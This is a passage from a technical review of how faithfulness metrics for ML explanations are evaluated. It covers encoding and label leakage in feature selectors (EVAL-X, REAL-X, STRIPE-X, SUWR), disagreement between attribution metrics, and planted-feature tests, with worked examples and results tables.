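A jointly trained selector also tends to leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, heart images are the most informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can mark the heart images for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can then infer from the mask whether troponin was abnormal. Marking troponin as well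 would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the selector tends to omit it, and a doctor reading the mask would not learn that it mattered.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extend this result to any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in. The selector can leave the feature out whenever its value is in the most common range, and the predictor can learn to infer that range from the feature's absence. If only the feature's sign matters, and it is positive half the time, the selector can leave it out of at least half of its masks without losing accuracy.

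Ellinson and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of an eleventh feature decides which of the other ten affect the label. INVASE marked the eleventh feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, although it matters for every input. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all relevant features. When they added the eleventh feature to its masks by hand, the share rose to at least 99.8%, so the eleventh feature accounted for nearly everything INVASE had missed.

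### Training an evaluator on random masks

EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, uses an evaluator model that has never seen the selector's masks:

1. Hide each feature of each training input with probability 1/2, regardless of its value.
2. Train a model to predict the label from what is left.
3. Freeze this model and give it the selections to be scored.

The random masks are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator model can't learn to infer the label from which features are masked. With enough data and training, it learns the probability of each label given the values of any set of features. ROAR doesn't have this protection, because it trains a new model on the explanation method's own masks.

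REAL-X applies the same idea to producing explanations. It trains its predictor on random masks and trains the selector to find small masks that work well with that predictor. To check that any improvement came from this change, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. The table compares the methods on digits and on one of the datasets with a steering feature.

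| Method | Digits: accuracy, own predictor | Digits: accuracy, EVAL-X | Steering feature selected | Steering data: accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 68.6% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 35.0% | 68.5% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 41.1% | 66.8% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24.3% | 68.4% |

The digit results exaggerate REAL-X's advantage. For each method, the study chose the smallest selections that kept that method's predictor within five percentage points of the full network. A method that encodes the answer in its choice of pixels can do this with very few of them, so L2X was scored on one pixel while REAL-X presumably had many more. The scores show that L2X relied on such a code, but they don't compare the methods with the same number of pixels.

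EVAL-X also has an out-of-distribution problem. Hiding each pixel with probability 1/2 leaves about 392 of the 784 visible, so the evaluator model is almost never trained on an image with only one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues found that the evaluator performed about as well as separate models trained on each set of features, but nobody could run that check for every subset of 784 pixels. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no model could reach 96% accuracy from the brightness of one pixel. A difference of a few percentage points between two sparse masks would be harder to trust.

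Another test used chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X, INVASE and BASE-X fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to guessing, while REAL-X did better. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank (1.08), followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). These rankings are good evidence that REAL-X selects medically plausible regions, but they don't show whether the model used those regions.

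### A definition, with three coins

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem without referring to how a method was trained. A selection is encoding if, for some sets S that the selector chooses,

P(y | values of S, and the selector chose S) ≠ P(y | values of S).

The label y still depends on which features were chosen, even when their values are known. If it didn't, the values alone would contain all the information about the label that the explanation does.

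One of their examples has three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Consider a selector that marks a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Someone who knows this rule can predict the label from the marked coin with probability 0.9. The coin's value alone is less informative. If a = 1, there is an even chance that the label follows a and an even chance that it follows b, which is unrelated to a, so

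P(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Since 0.9 and 0.7 differ, the selection is encoding.

SHAP can also produce such masks, even without a trained selector. Suppose a model has learned the coins perfectly, and we compute SHAP scores for its predicted class, averaging over the values of absent coins. The coin that the label follows always scores 0.3 and c scores 0.2 or 0, so keeping only the top feature gives the encoding selection above. This problem disappears with k = 2. If a and b differ, the top two features are c and the coin that the label follows. If a and b match, the top two are a and b. In both cases, their values alone predict the label with probability 0.9.

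Puli and colleagues use the version of EVAL-X that averages the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. For the selection that follows c, the evaluator model gives probability 0.7 to a prediction that is right 90% of the time, so the score is

0.9 · ln 0.7 + 0.1 · ln 0.3 = −0.441.

| Selection | EVAL-X score (higher is better) | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| c, and the coin it points to | −0.325 | No |
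| Only the coin that c points to | −0.441 | Yes |
| Always a | −0.611 | No |
| Always c | −0.693 | No |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding selection above the other two that mark a single coin. The evaluator model has no information about the selector's rule, but the selector uses c to choose a value that usually indicates the right label.

### Weak and strong detection

A test weakly detects encoding if no encoding selection gets the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding selection scores higher than every encoding one.

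| Test | Weak detection | Strong detection |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | No | No |
| FRESH | No | No |
| EVAL-X | Yes | No |
| STRIPE-X | Yes | Yes |

ROAR gives its best score when a new model can learn nothing from the features that remain. In the coin example, the selector removes a when c = 1, which leaves c and the irrelevant coin b. When c = 0, it removes b, which leaves c and a, and a is now the irrelevant coin. The encoding selection therefore gets a perfect score, although it never marks c. Puli and colleagues treat FRESH, a method for text, as a version of this test that deletes the selected words instead of masking them, and the same argument applies.

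EVAL-X is a weak detector because its maximum, −0.325 here, requires the selected values to predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of features adds no further information about the label. But people usually want short explanations, and a limit on size can make the maximum unattainable. When only one coin can be selected, the highest possible score is −0.441, and the encoding selection achieves it.

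REAL-X has the same weakness because it trains its selector against this kind of evaluator. When Puli and colleagues let it select only one feature in a simulation like the coins, it made the encoding selection on at least 80% of inputs. On an image task where it could select only one patch, it did so every time.

Even weak detection requires log-probabilities. If we measure accuracy instead, the selection that follows c scores 90%, the same as the full input. Jethani and colleagues reported accuracy in 2021, which helps explain why L2X scored almost the same as REAL-X on the steering data (68.4% against 68.6%) despite usually leaving out the steering feature.

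### STRIPE-X: adding a penalty

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ.

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose this set, given the values in the set. It measures how much information the choice adds about the label beyond the values themselves, and it is zero exactly when the selection isn't encoding. To estimate φ, Puli and colleagues train another model to predict from the selected values whether the selector chose that set, with and without the label as an extra input. If the label improves the predictions, the selection is encoding.

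In the coin example, the encoding selection has φ = 0.102. The paper uses α = 20 in all its experiments, which would lower this selection's score from −0.441 to −2.48. The scores of the non-encoding selections don't change. Ignoring the features and giving each label probability 1/2 scores −0.693. No non-encoding selection can score lower than this, because knowing the selected values can't make the best available prediction worse on average. A score below −0.693 is therefore a sign of encoding.

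One test of this used pictures made of two colour patches and two photographs, each of a cat or a dog. The colour indicates which photograph determines the label. ROAR's score here is the prediction loss on what remains after the selected features are removed.

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
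| Only the animal that the colour points to | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best matches the full prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One colour patch for each label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding selections (the last three rows) below both of the others. But the penalty in the third row was only 0.46, and it would have been 4.3 if the networks had recognised every cat and dog. Errors this large didn't spoil the ranking here, but they could make STRIPE-X miss a milder case of encoding.

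In the proof of strong detection, α is chosen after the explanations to compare are fixed, so slight encoding can go undetected for any α set in advance. Suppose a selector marks feature a for 39 inputs in 40 and feature b for the rest, which are chosen at random from the inputs with c = 0. This is encoding, but with α = 20 it scores about −0.65, which is above the threshold.

Errors in the evaluator model can also inflate scores. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that is wrongly certain of one label whenever its input includes a particular noise feature, and of the other label whenever its input includes a second noise feature. A selector could get a perfect EVAL-X score by marking whichever noise feature makes the evaluator predict the correct label. Searching for selections with high scores is therefore riskier than scoring selections that already exist.

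### Selections made by a language model

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to check selections by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective describing the writer's day and one describing a film. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The model had to state the sentiment about the film and select the words behind its answer.

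The score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. On more than 70% of the data, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Someone reading the explanation would wrongly think that only the adjective mattered. The troponin example had the same omission, but here nobody had trained the model to select features for a predictor.

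The prompt included instructions to give all the words the model had looked at, which would have included the second sentence, but also to give as few words as possible. The result may therefore partly reflect how Llama 3 balanced these conflicting instructions, and a prompt without the request for brevity would be a fairer test. The score also covers only the five most common selections, which account for 8,136 of the reviews.

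### Leaving out the evidence against a class

An explanation can also reveal a label by leaving out the evidence against it. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM explain one class at a time and give low scores to features that count against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call such methods class-dependent. If a researcher uses the true label to choose which class to explain, the top features can predict that label better than the full input does. This is label leakage, since the extra accuracy comes from the label the researcher supplied.

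Their example is a hospital note with the words "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of being readmitted might be 55% given the whole note, but appear to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies".

Explaining the predicted class instead prevents this leakage on average, because the prediction contains only information already in the input. But a single explanation can still make the predicted class look too certain. In the running example, keeping features 1 and 2 and leaving out feature 3 raises the probability from 0.924 to 0.989.

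Jethani and colleagues recommend valuing a set of features by how closely it reproduces all the class probabilities:

value(S) = −Σ P(y | x) · ln[P(y | x) / P(y | x_S)], summed over the classes,

where x_S stands for the values in S. The best possible value is zero. If we use the running model's outputs as the probabilities, the mask of features 1 and 2 gets −0.084 and the mask of feature 1 alone gets zero, since it reproduces 0.924 exactly. They call methods based on such comparisons distribution-aware, and propose a version of SHAP that uses this value.

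One study compared ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes, using an insertion test with an evaluator model trained on random masks. On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods scored better with a few features than with the full input when they explained the true label. Distribution-aware methods showed a smaller gain, which can only come from errors in the evaluator model.

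The results were mixed when the methods explained the predicted class. The distribution-aware FastSHAP-KL was clearly best on retinal photographs. REAL-X and Grad-CAM effectively tied on heart recordings, scoring −0.068 and −0.069. LIME and a version of SHAP did best on the discharge notes, but only slightly. The evidence against explaining the true label is therefore strong, but the evidence for replacing ordinary SHAP or LIME explanations of the predicted class is much weaker. It may even be right to give a rejected loan applicant only the reasons for the rejection, as long as she knows that the list leaves out whatever counted in her favour.

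### Selecting features without leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, examine when a selector reveals nothing beyond the values it shows. They use "label leakage" for what Puli and colleagues call encoding, and add "feature leakage", which occurs when the choice of features reveals something about the values of the unselected ones. A selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a set depends only on the values of the features in that set.

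This condition is stricter than the absence of encoding. In the coin example, the SHAP masks with k = 2 are not encoding, but they do show feature leakage. If c = 1 and the mask is {a, c}, we can infer that b differs from a, because otherwise SHAP would have marked b instead of c. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated. The coins are a counterexample, because b is correlated with the label overall but irrelevant once we know that c = 1. This kind of leakage seems harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the marked values support the prediction.

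Their method, SUWR, meets the condition by selecting features in rounds:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Using only the values revealed so far, decide whether to stop.
3. If not, use the same values to choose what to reveal next, and repeat.
4. Never hide a feature again once it has been revealed.

For the coins, SUWR can reveal c first and then use its value to choose between a and b. This gives full predictive accuracy with two coins, and the selection includes c, which guides the decision. If only one coin were allowed, SUWR would have to choose it before seeing any values, and the best achievable score would be −0.611. The first choice never depends on the input. For photographs, the position of the first patch must therefore come from the same distribution whatever the picture shows.

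To test for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten binary features, small enough that they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage at each average mask size. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, another selection method, all exceeded this limit, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on five pairs of features. SUWR stayed close to the limit without exceeding it.

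SUWR guarantees that the prediction used nothing outside the mask, but not that everything in the mask mattered, since the predictor can ignore a feature revealed in an early round. SUWR also builds a new model, so it can't explain an existing classifier.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson and colleagues propose training the selector and predictor jointly, but filling the gaps with random values drawn from each feature's usual distribution instead of zeros. The predictor then can't easily distinguish real values from random ones, so the selector can no longer use the mask to encode the answer. The method marked the steering feature for nearly every input and took about 5 seconds to train and run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and over an hour for INVASE.

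Ellinson and colleagues also list REAL-X as free of leakage, whereas the two papers from 2024 found that it leaks. They disagree partly because their tests differ. Ellinson and colleagues let a method mark as many features as it needs and check whether it marks the steering feature, which REAL-X always does. REAL-X fails when a limit on the number of features it can mark forces it to leave something out.

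The papers also mean different things by leakage. Ellinson and colleagues want to stop the predictor from reading the mask, but a person reading the explanation still sees it. They say leakage is impossible if the mask is binary and the replacement values follow the correct distribution given the selected features. Independent random coins satisfy this condition. Yet if only one coin may be kept, a selector that follows c scores higher than one that always keeps a. The predictor can assign probability 0.9 to the more likely label when the values it sees for a and b match, and 0.5 when they differ, for an average log score of −0.509 compared with −0.611. The selection that scores higher is therefore encoding, even though the predictor can't see the mask.

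### Does an evaluator model test the original model?

A serious objection to EVAL-X and STRIPE-X is that an evaluator model measures how much information features contain about a label, not how the original model responds to them. Liu and colleagues say that selection methods like theirs explain the link between a text and its label, not the output of a particular model. If a bank's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the features that predict whether she would repay may have little to do with why it rejected her.

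Training the evaluator model on the original model's predictions instead of the true labels partly solves the problem. The score then measures how well the selected values predict the original model's output. Puli and colleagues describe this option, and Jethani and colleagues also allowed for it in 2021.

This still doesn't show which features the model uses. If features 3 and 4 of the running example always occur together, either one gives the evaluator model the same information, so the masks {3} and {4} get the same score even though the features have opposite effects on the original model. Similarly, if a bank's model uses income and ignores a column for tax paid, a notice that lists tax could score almost as well as one that lists income.

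Encoding, on the other hand, is a question about information, so an evaluator model is suitable for detecting it, whereas running the original model on masked inputs is not. An evaluator model could also help answer the open question of whether new networks trained on the CIFAR-10 fragments of Carter and colleagues learned from the pixel values or from the choice of pixels. One could train the evaluator on random fragments of the same size. If it could then classify the selected fragments, their pixel values would have to be informative, though, as with the coins, the choice of pixels could still add information.

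## Do the metrics agree with each other and with known answers?

Two metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite ways. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four attribution methods to explain a small network's prediction for one sentence of a film review. LIME's explanation was the worst of the four by sufficiency, and the best came from word omission, which scores each word by how far the probability falls without it. The two methods swapped places when the explanations were ranked by the share of words one has to delete before the predicted class changes.

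A conflict like this doesn't show which metric is wrong, or whether either is. To find out more, researchers have compared metrics over thousands of explanations, checked whether the metrics give real explanations better scores than random ones, and trained models whose important features they knew in advance.

### Agreement across images

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) correlated the scores that different metrics gave to attribution maps. As Gevaert and colleagues describe the study, the scores depended heavily on details such as whether removed pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. Although the metrics were all supposed to measure accuracy, they did not seem to measure the same thing.

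Gevaert and colleagues extended this to 14 metrics, more than a dozen attribution methods and eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. For each attribution method, they computed the rank correlation between two metrics' scores, then averaged over the methods. Most of the correlations were low. The main exceptions were strong negative correlations between metrics that run the same test in opposite orders, such as deleting the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant first. Because low scores are good in one order and high scores in the other, Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the two metrics in such a pair are largely redundant.

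These correlations show whether two metrics give good scores to the same images, not whether they rank the attribution methods in the same order. Versions of a metric that use different replacement values can also rank the methods differently despite a high correlation, such as the 0.87 between deletion with a constant colour and deletion with blur on ImageNet.

The study also measured how consistently each metric ranks the methods from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

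alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings are random. If the rankings for different images disagree 80% as much as random ones would, alpha is 0.2. Alpha was fairly low for most metrics, and insertion's was among the lowest on nearly every dataset. An attribution method may really explain some images better than others, so low values aren't necessarily a fault in the metrics. But they do mean that a handful of examples isn't enough to tell which method is better.

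Which attribution method scores better also depends on the dataset. DeepLIFT traces a prediction back through the network by comparing each neuron with its value on a reference input, and DeepSHAP does this for many reference inputs, which takes much longer. DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on a majority of handwritten digits by almost all metrics. Tests on digits alone would therefore have favoured DeepLIFT, which is probably the wrong choice for photographs.

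### Real explanations against random scores

At a minimum, a metric should usually rank a real explanation above random scores. Chan and colleagues call the share of cases in which it does so the metric's diagnosticity. They tested six metrics on two models, BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN), and on three datasets of film reviews and news articles. For each combination of model and dataset, they drew 8,000 pairs, each containing an explanation from an attribution method and random scores for the same text.

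| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Class change after deleting the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

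Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averaged here over five mask sizes. Monotonicity is the correlation between each word's score and the class probability as words are added back to the text, least important first.

The score in the last row is worse than guessing because the metric nearly always gives a tie, which the study counts as a failure. Ties are common because deleting any single word rarely changes the predicted class. The metric is therefore uninformative about most single explanations, although its average over a large dataset could still be useful.

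Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The main reason to prefer them to monotonicity is speed, since sufficiency beats monotonicity by only 0.3 percentage points on either model, which is within sampling error.

A diagnosticity of 77% is also hard to judge. The measure treats every attribution method's output as more faithful than random scores. The paper proves that if this assumption holds with probability above 1 − ε for each pair, the error is less than ε, but it assumes that ε is small without measuring it. Each real explanation came from one of six variants of four methods, chosen at random. If one variant were no better than random, even a perfect metric would score only 5/6 + 1/12, or 92%. The test may also favour metrics that resemble the attribution methods. Word omission scores words by deleting them, so its explanations should do well on any metric that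 deletes words.

It is also much easier for a metric to score real explanations above noise than to rank two real explanations correctly. For the film review above, a metric with high diagnosticity and one with moderate diagnosticity gave LIME opposite ranks, and we can't tell from this test which was right.

### The same test on another model

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues applied the same metric to different networks and datasets. They ranked eight attribution methods by how a classifier's accuracy fell as they removed pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite images, food, everyday objects and places), but did not train every network on every dataset, so they had 26 test cases in all.

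The rank correlation between the resulting lists was computed for each of the nine combinations of three networks and three datasets, and correlations above 0.8 were counted as strong.

| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did very well on one network trained on ImageNet but ranked third from last on the same kind of network trained on images of food.

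The threshold of 0.8 is demanding for a list of only eight methods. If the top method drops to fifth place and the four methods below it each move up by one, the correlation falls to 0.76. Some methods may also have scored so closely that small differences decided their order. These counts therefore show that a ranking from one network is a poor guide to the exact order on another, though the rankings may still have been related.

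The result for the order of removal seems to contradict the claim by Gevaert and colleagues that the two orders are redundant. This is probably because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores over images and removed at most 15% of the pixels, whereas Duan and colleagues correlated rankings of methods and removed much more. Running both orders is safer for ranking methods. ROAD is meant to make the two orders agree by filling gaps from neighbouring pixels, but in a smaller test with two networks on different datasets, none of the correlations between its rankings was strong.

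The rankings were much more stable during training. For one network trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the data each differed by one change from the ranking after 200 passes. This suggests that the differences between networks are not just noise. But it isn't evidence that any ranking is correct, because a bias from the architecture or the replacement value would be just as stable.

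To get an overall ranking, the study combines the test cases into a score called Meta-Rank. If method A ranks above method B in a share P of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

ln(P / (1 − P)).

Input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, scored highest at 2.32. Integrated gradients came next with 2.07. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to input × gradient winning 56% of the cases, so the two are practically tied. Deconvolution, an early method based on running the network backwards, came last with −3.97.

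Duan and colleagues hope that distortions from masking will partly cancel out over many test cases. This would work if the distortions went in different directions, but all six networks are convolutional, and any bias they share would remain in the average. An average is also unsuitable for explaining one particular model if the ranking depends on the model. Gevaert and colleagues advise repeating the comparison for each use, which seems better for explaining a single model.

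### Opposite results on the same explanations

Kavak and Wachinger's *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) shows how metrics can disagree even when the model, images and explanations are all the same. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. Some recent methods instead follow a curved path through images produced by a generative model. To test whether the curve helps, Kavak and Wachinger took the baseline and path that a generator produced for each image, and compared the attribution along that path with the attribution along a straight line between the same end points.

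The results below are for one generator, PixelDiT, and a Vision Transformer that identifies 37 breeds of cat and dog. Each row covers about 1,480 photographs. The two localisation scores compare the top-ranked pixels with a hand-drawn outline of the animal. One uses the top 1,000 pixels, and the other as many as the outline contains.

| Metric | Curved | Straight | Straight minus curved (95% interval) | Better path |
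|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.257 | −0.0030 (−0.0069 to 0.0009) | None detected |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.665 | 0.656 | −0.0092 (−0.0128 to −0.0055) | Curved |
| Top 1,000 pixels on the animal | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.0083 (0.0048 to 0.0117) | Straight |
| Outline-sized set on the animal | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.0047 (0.0036 to 0.0058) | Straight |

Both conclusions can be correct, because insertion and localisation measure different properties. Suppose that in the four-feature model, z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5, features 2 and 4 are patches of the animal and features 1 and 3 are background. The ranking 1, 2, 4, 3 has an insertion area of 0.891, and one of its top two features is on the animal. The ranking 2, 4, 1, 3 has an insertion area of 0.859, and both of its top two are on the animal. The first ranking restores the prediction better because it starts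 with feature 1, which has the largest positive weight, but it locates the animal less well because that feature is in the background.

Computing a localisation score from an attribution doesn't involve running the model, so unless we already know that the model relies on the animal, the score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Deletion and insertion run the model on mostly different inputs, so a change in the ranking can affect one score while barely changing the other. The deletion scores show no detectable difference between the straight and curved paths, but the interval allows for an advantage of up to 0.007 for the straight path or 0.001 for the curved one.

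All these differences are small. The localisation result means about 8 more of the top 1,000 pixels were on the animal. The insertion result is statistically clear mainly because there were so many photographs. Its average difference is only 0.13 standard deviations, so if the differences are roughly normally distributed, the curved path did better on about 55% of the photographs. So small an improvement would hardly justify running a large generator for every explanation.

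Kavak and Wachinger ran 96 such tests of curved against straight paths, over two generators, three datasets, two classifiers and up to nine metrics. If there were no real differences, we would still expect about five results with p < 0.05. They therefore used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 96, the next by 95, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. On another classifier of the same pets, the straight path had a slightly better insertion score, with p = 0.0495 and an interval that just excluded zero, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

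With the other generator, a diffusion model, the straight path did better than the curved path in 33 of 48 tests and worse in 3. With PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, and no difference was detected in 25. The paper summarises the PixelDiT result by saying that the straight path did better or no difference was detected in 35 of the 48 tests, but the same count for the curved path is 38. The results support the claim that curved paths bring no consistent benefit, but not that straight paths are always at least as good.

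### Planting a feature the model must use

None of these comparisons can show which metric is right, because nobody knows which features the models used. Planted-answer tests get around this by changing the training data. Zhou and colleagues do it in two steps:

1. Keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, nothing in the original input predicts the new label.
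2. Alter the inputs of one class, for example by adding a watermark.

A model can't be expected to exceed an accuracy of max(r, 1 − r) without using the alteration. If r = 0.5 and the model is more than 95% accurate on new data, the alteration must account for nearly all of its success.

They then measure what share of the total attribution falls in the region F that the alteration can affect:

share = Σ |sᵢ| for the features in F / Σ |sᵢ| for all features,

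where sᵢ is the score of feature i. For a watermark, F includes the corner where the watermark would be even in images without one, because the model can treat its absence as evidence for the other class.

One study trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, using images altered with watermarks, blurring, noise, or changes of brightness or hue. About 70 classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered regions. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so an explanation of a negative prediction could easily mislead.

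Attention weights did worse. In beer reviews with random labels, the researchers replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The model reached 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the text.

The same test works directly on masks. Zhou and colleagues evaluated models that select words and then classify the review from the selection, using two scores:

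precision = marked features that are informative / all marked features,

recall = marked features that are informative / all informative features.

With one exception, the masks were close to the best possible on both scores for their size. In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only half of each review and were chosen at random in the other half. The masks then included some uninformative articles and missed some informative ones.

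A mask can have low recall and still describe the model correctly. In the simpler version, all the articles in a review are the same word, so a model could read only the first one. A mask with only that article would describe such a model perfectly but have low recall. We know which features carry the information because they were planted, but we don't know how many of them the model used.

### Does success on planted features carry over?

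Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, show that the design of the planted feature can determine which method scores best. They made two versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One had square patches with numbers that gave the class, and the other had horizontal stripes that encoded the class in binary. They also built two attribution methods, one that favours rectangular patches and one that averages the attribution across each horizontal band. Each method placed over 90% of its attribution correctly on the dataset it was designed for, and 60% or less on the other.

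They then applied ROAD to the dataset with square patches and to the original photographs. The method built for patches ranked first of four on the patched dataset and last on the original photographs. That method is not a realistic candidate for general use, but the ordinary methods in the test (Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP) also performed differently on the two datasets. A classifier that reads numbers in boxes is solving a different task from one that recognises animals, so the same explanation method may not suit both.

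A known answer can also expose a faulty metric. Li and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10. Both had the centre of every image removed, and the second also had a small area at the edge altered, in a position that depended on the class. Both versions lost most of the useful content, yet a network retrained on the second got close to 90% of the test images right, compared with well under 70% for the first. ROAR would have scored the second removal as much less damaging, although the network had just learned to identify the class from the position of the altered area.

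Some tests with a partly known answer don't require a new model. Impact coverage, one of the metrics in the study by Gevaert and colleagues, adds an adversarial patch to a photograph, a small pattern designed to change the model's prediction. If the predicted class changes, the patch caused it, so a good attribution should mark the patch. The score is the overlap between the patch and an equal number of top-ranked pixels. But the model may need only part of the patch. These patches also have sharp contrasts, so a method that only detects edges could score well.

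Synthetic scenes avoid another problem, the hole left by removing part of a photograph. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Duan and colleagues cite, contains artificial birds for testing explanations part by part. The computer can redraw a bird without its beak and still produce a complete picture. The test then measures how much the beak matters to a model trained on artificial birds, which may work differently from a model trained on real ones.

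Failing a test with a planted feature is more informative than passing one. If a method can't find a watermark that determines every prediction, we have good reason to doubt it would find a subtler artefact in hospital X-rays. But a method that does find the watermark may still miss evidence that is faint, spread out or dependent on several features together. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that has to use a known feature and check that their method finds it before they apply the method to the real model. The dry run is more useful if the planted feature resembles the fault they are worried about.

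### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues propose judging attributions by two properties that resemble precision and recall. Soundness is the degree to which the features with attribution are really predictive. Completeness is how well the attribution reveals all of the predictive features. (Kelly and Chockler's "complete" masks are something else.)

Suppose the predictive features are 1, 2 and 4. A mask that selects only feature 1 is perfectly sound but incomplete, while a mask that selects every feature is complete but not sound. Reporting both soundness and completeness reveals the flaw in either mask.

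Unlike deletion and insertion, the proposed measures use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. In one of the paper's examples, the scores (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) get identical deletion curves. The paper reports that its measures separate attribution methods more clearly than existing measures do. This advantage applies to scores but not to masks.

The measures also still need known correct attributions to check against. An ordinary model has none, so the result depends on how one chooses to change the input.

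### What to report in a comparison

Gevaert and colleagues suggest a procedure for choosing an attribution method, and most of it also applies to masks. The user first picks a control, such as random scores, and selects metrics that aren't redundant. The user then discards methods that fail a basic sanity check, tests the rest against the control, and makes pairwise comparisons, image by image, of those that pass. For masks, the control should be random masks of the same size.

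It is best to choose the metrics before seeing the results and to say what property each one measures. In the comparison of curved and straight paths, researchers who reported only insertion could have recommended the curved path for the pet classifier, and those who reported only localisation could have recommended the straight one. Averaging the two metrics would have hidden this disagreement.

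Each difference needs an interval and an indication of its practical size, such as the share of images on which one method does better. To claim that two methods are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. If they had chosen 0.01 for the pet classifier, the whole interval for deletion would be within that margin, and they could reasonably call the two paths equivalent on that metric. They could not call them equivalent on insertion, because its interval extends to −0.0128.

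A general claim about an attribution method needs evidence from several models and datasets, with results reported separately for each. For someone who has to explain the decisions of one bank's model, results on that model matter more than any average.

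## Can an explanation score well without explaining the model?

Anyone who can run a model can compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for many masks and keep the one with the best score. In the running example, z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5, only six masks have two features, and trying them all shows that {1, 2} and {1, 4} tie for the best value of both scores. This search requires no theory of what makes a feature important.

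Zhou and Shah argue that every metric of agreement with model behaviour defines its own best explanation. If a good score means a good explanation, they ask why one should compute LIME or SHAP and then score the result, instead of searching directly for the explanation with the best score. Word omission, an existing method, always gets a perfect 1 on the metric that correlates word scores with the effects of removing single words, because it uses those effects as its scores.

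The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A search for high-scoring masks might find some that score well for reasons unrelated to how the model handles the full input.

### Searching for the best score

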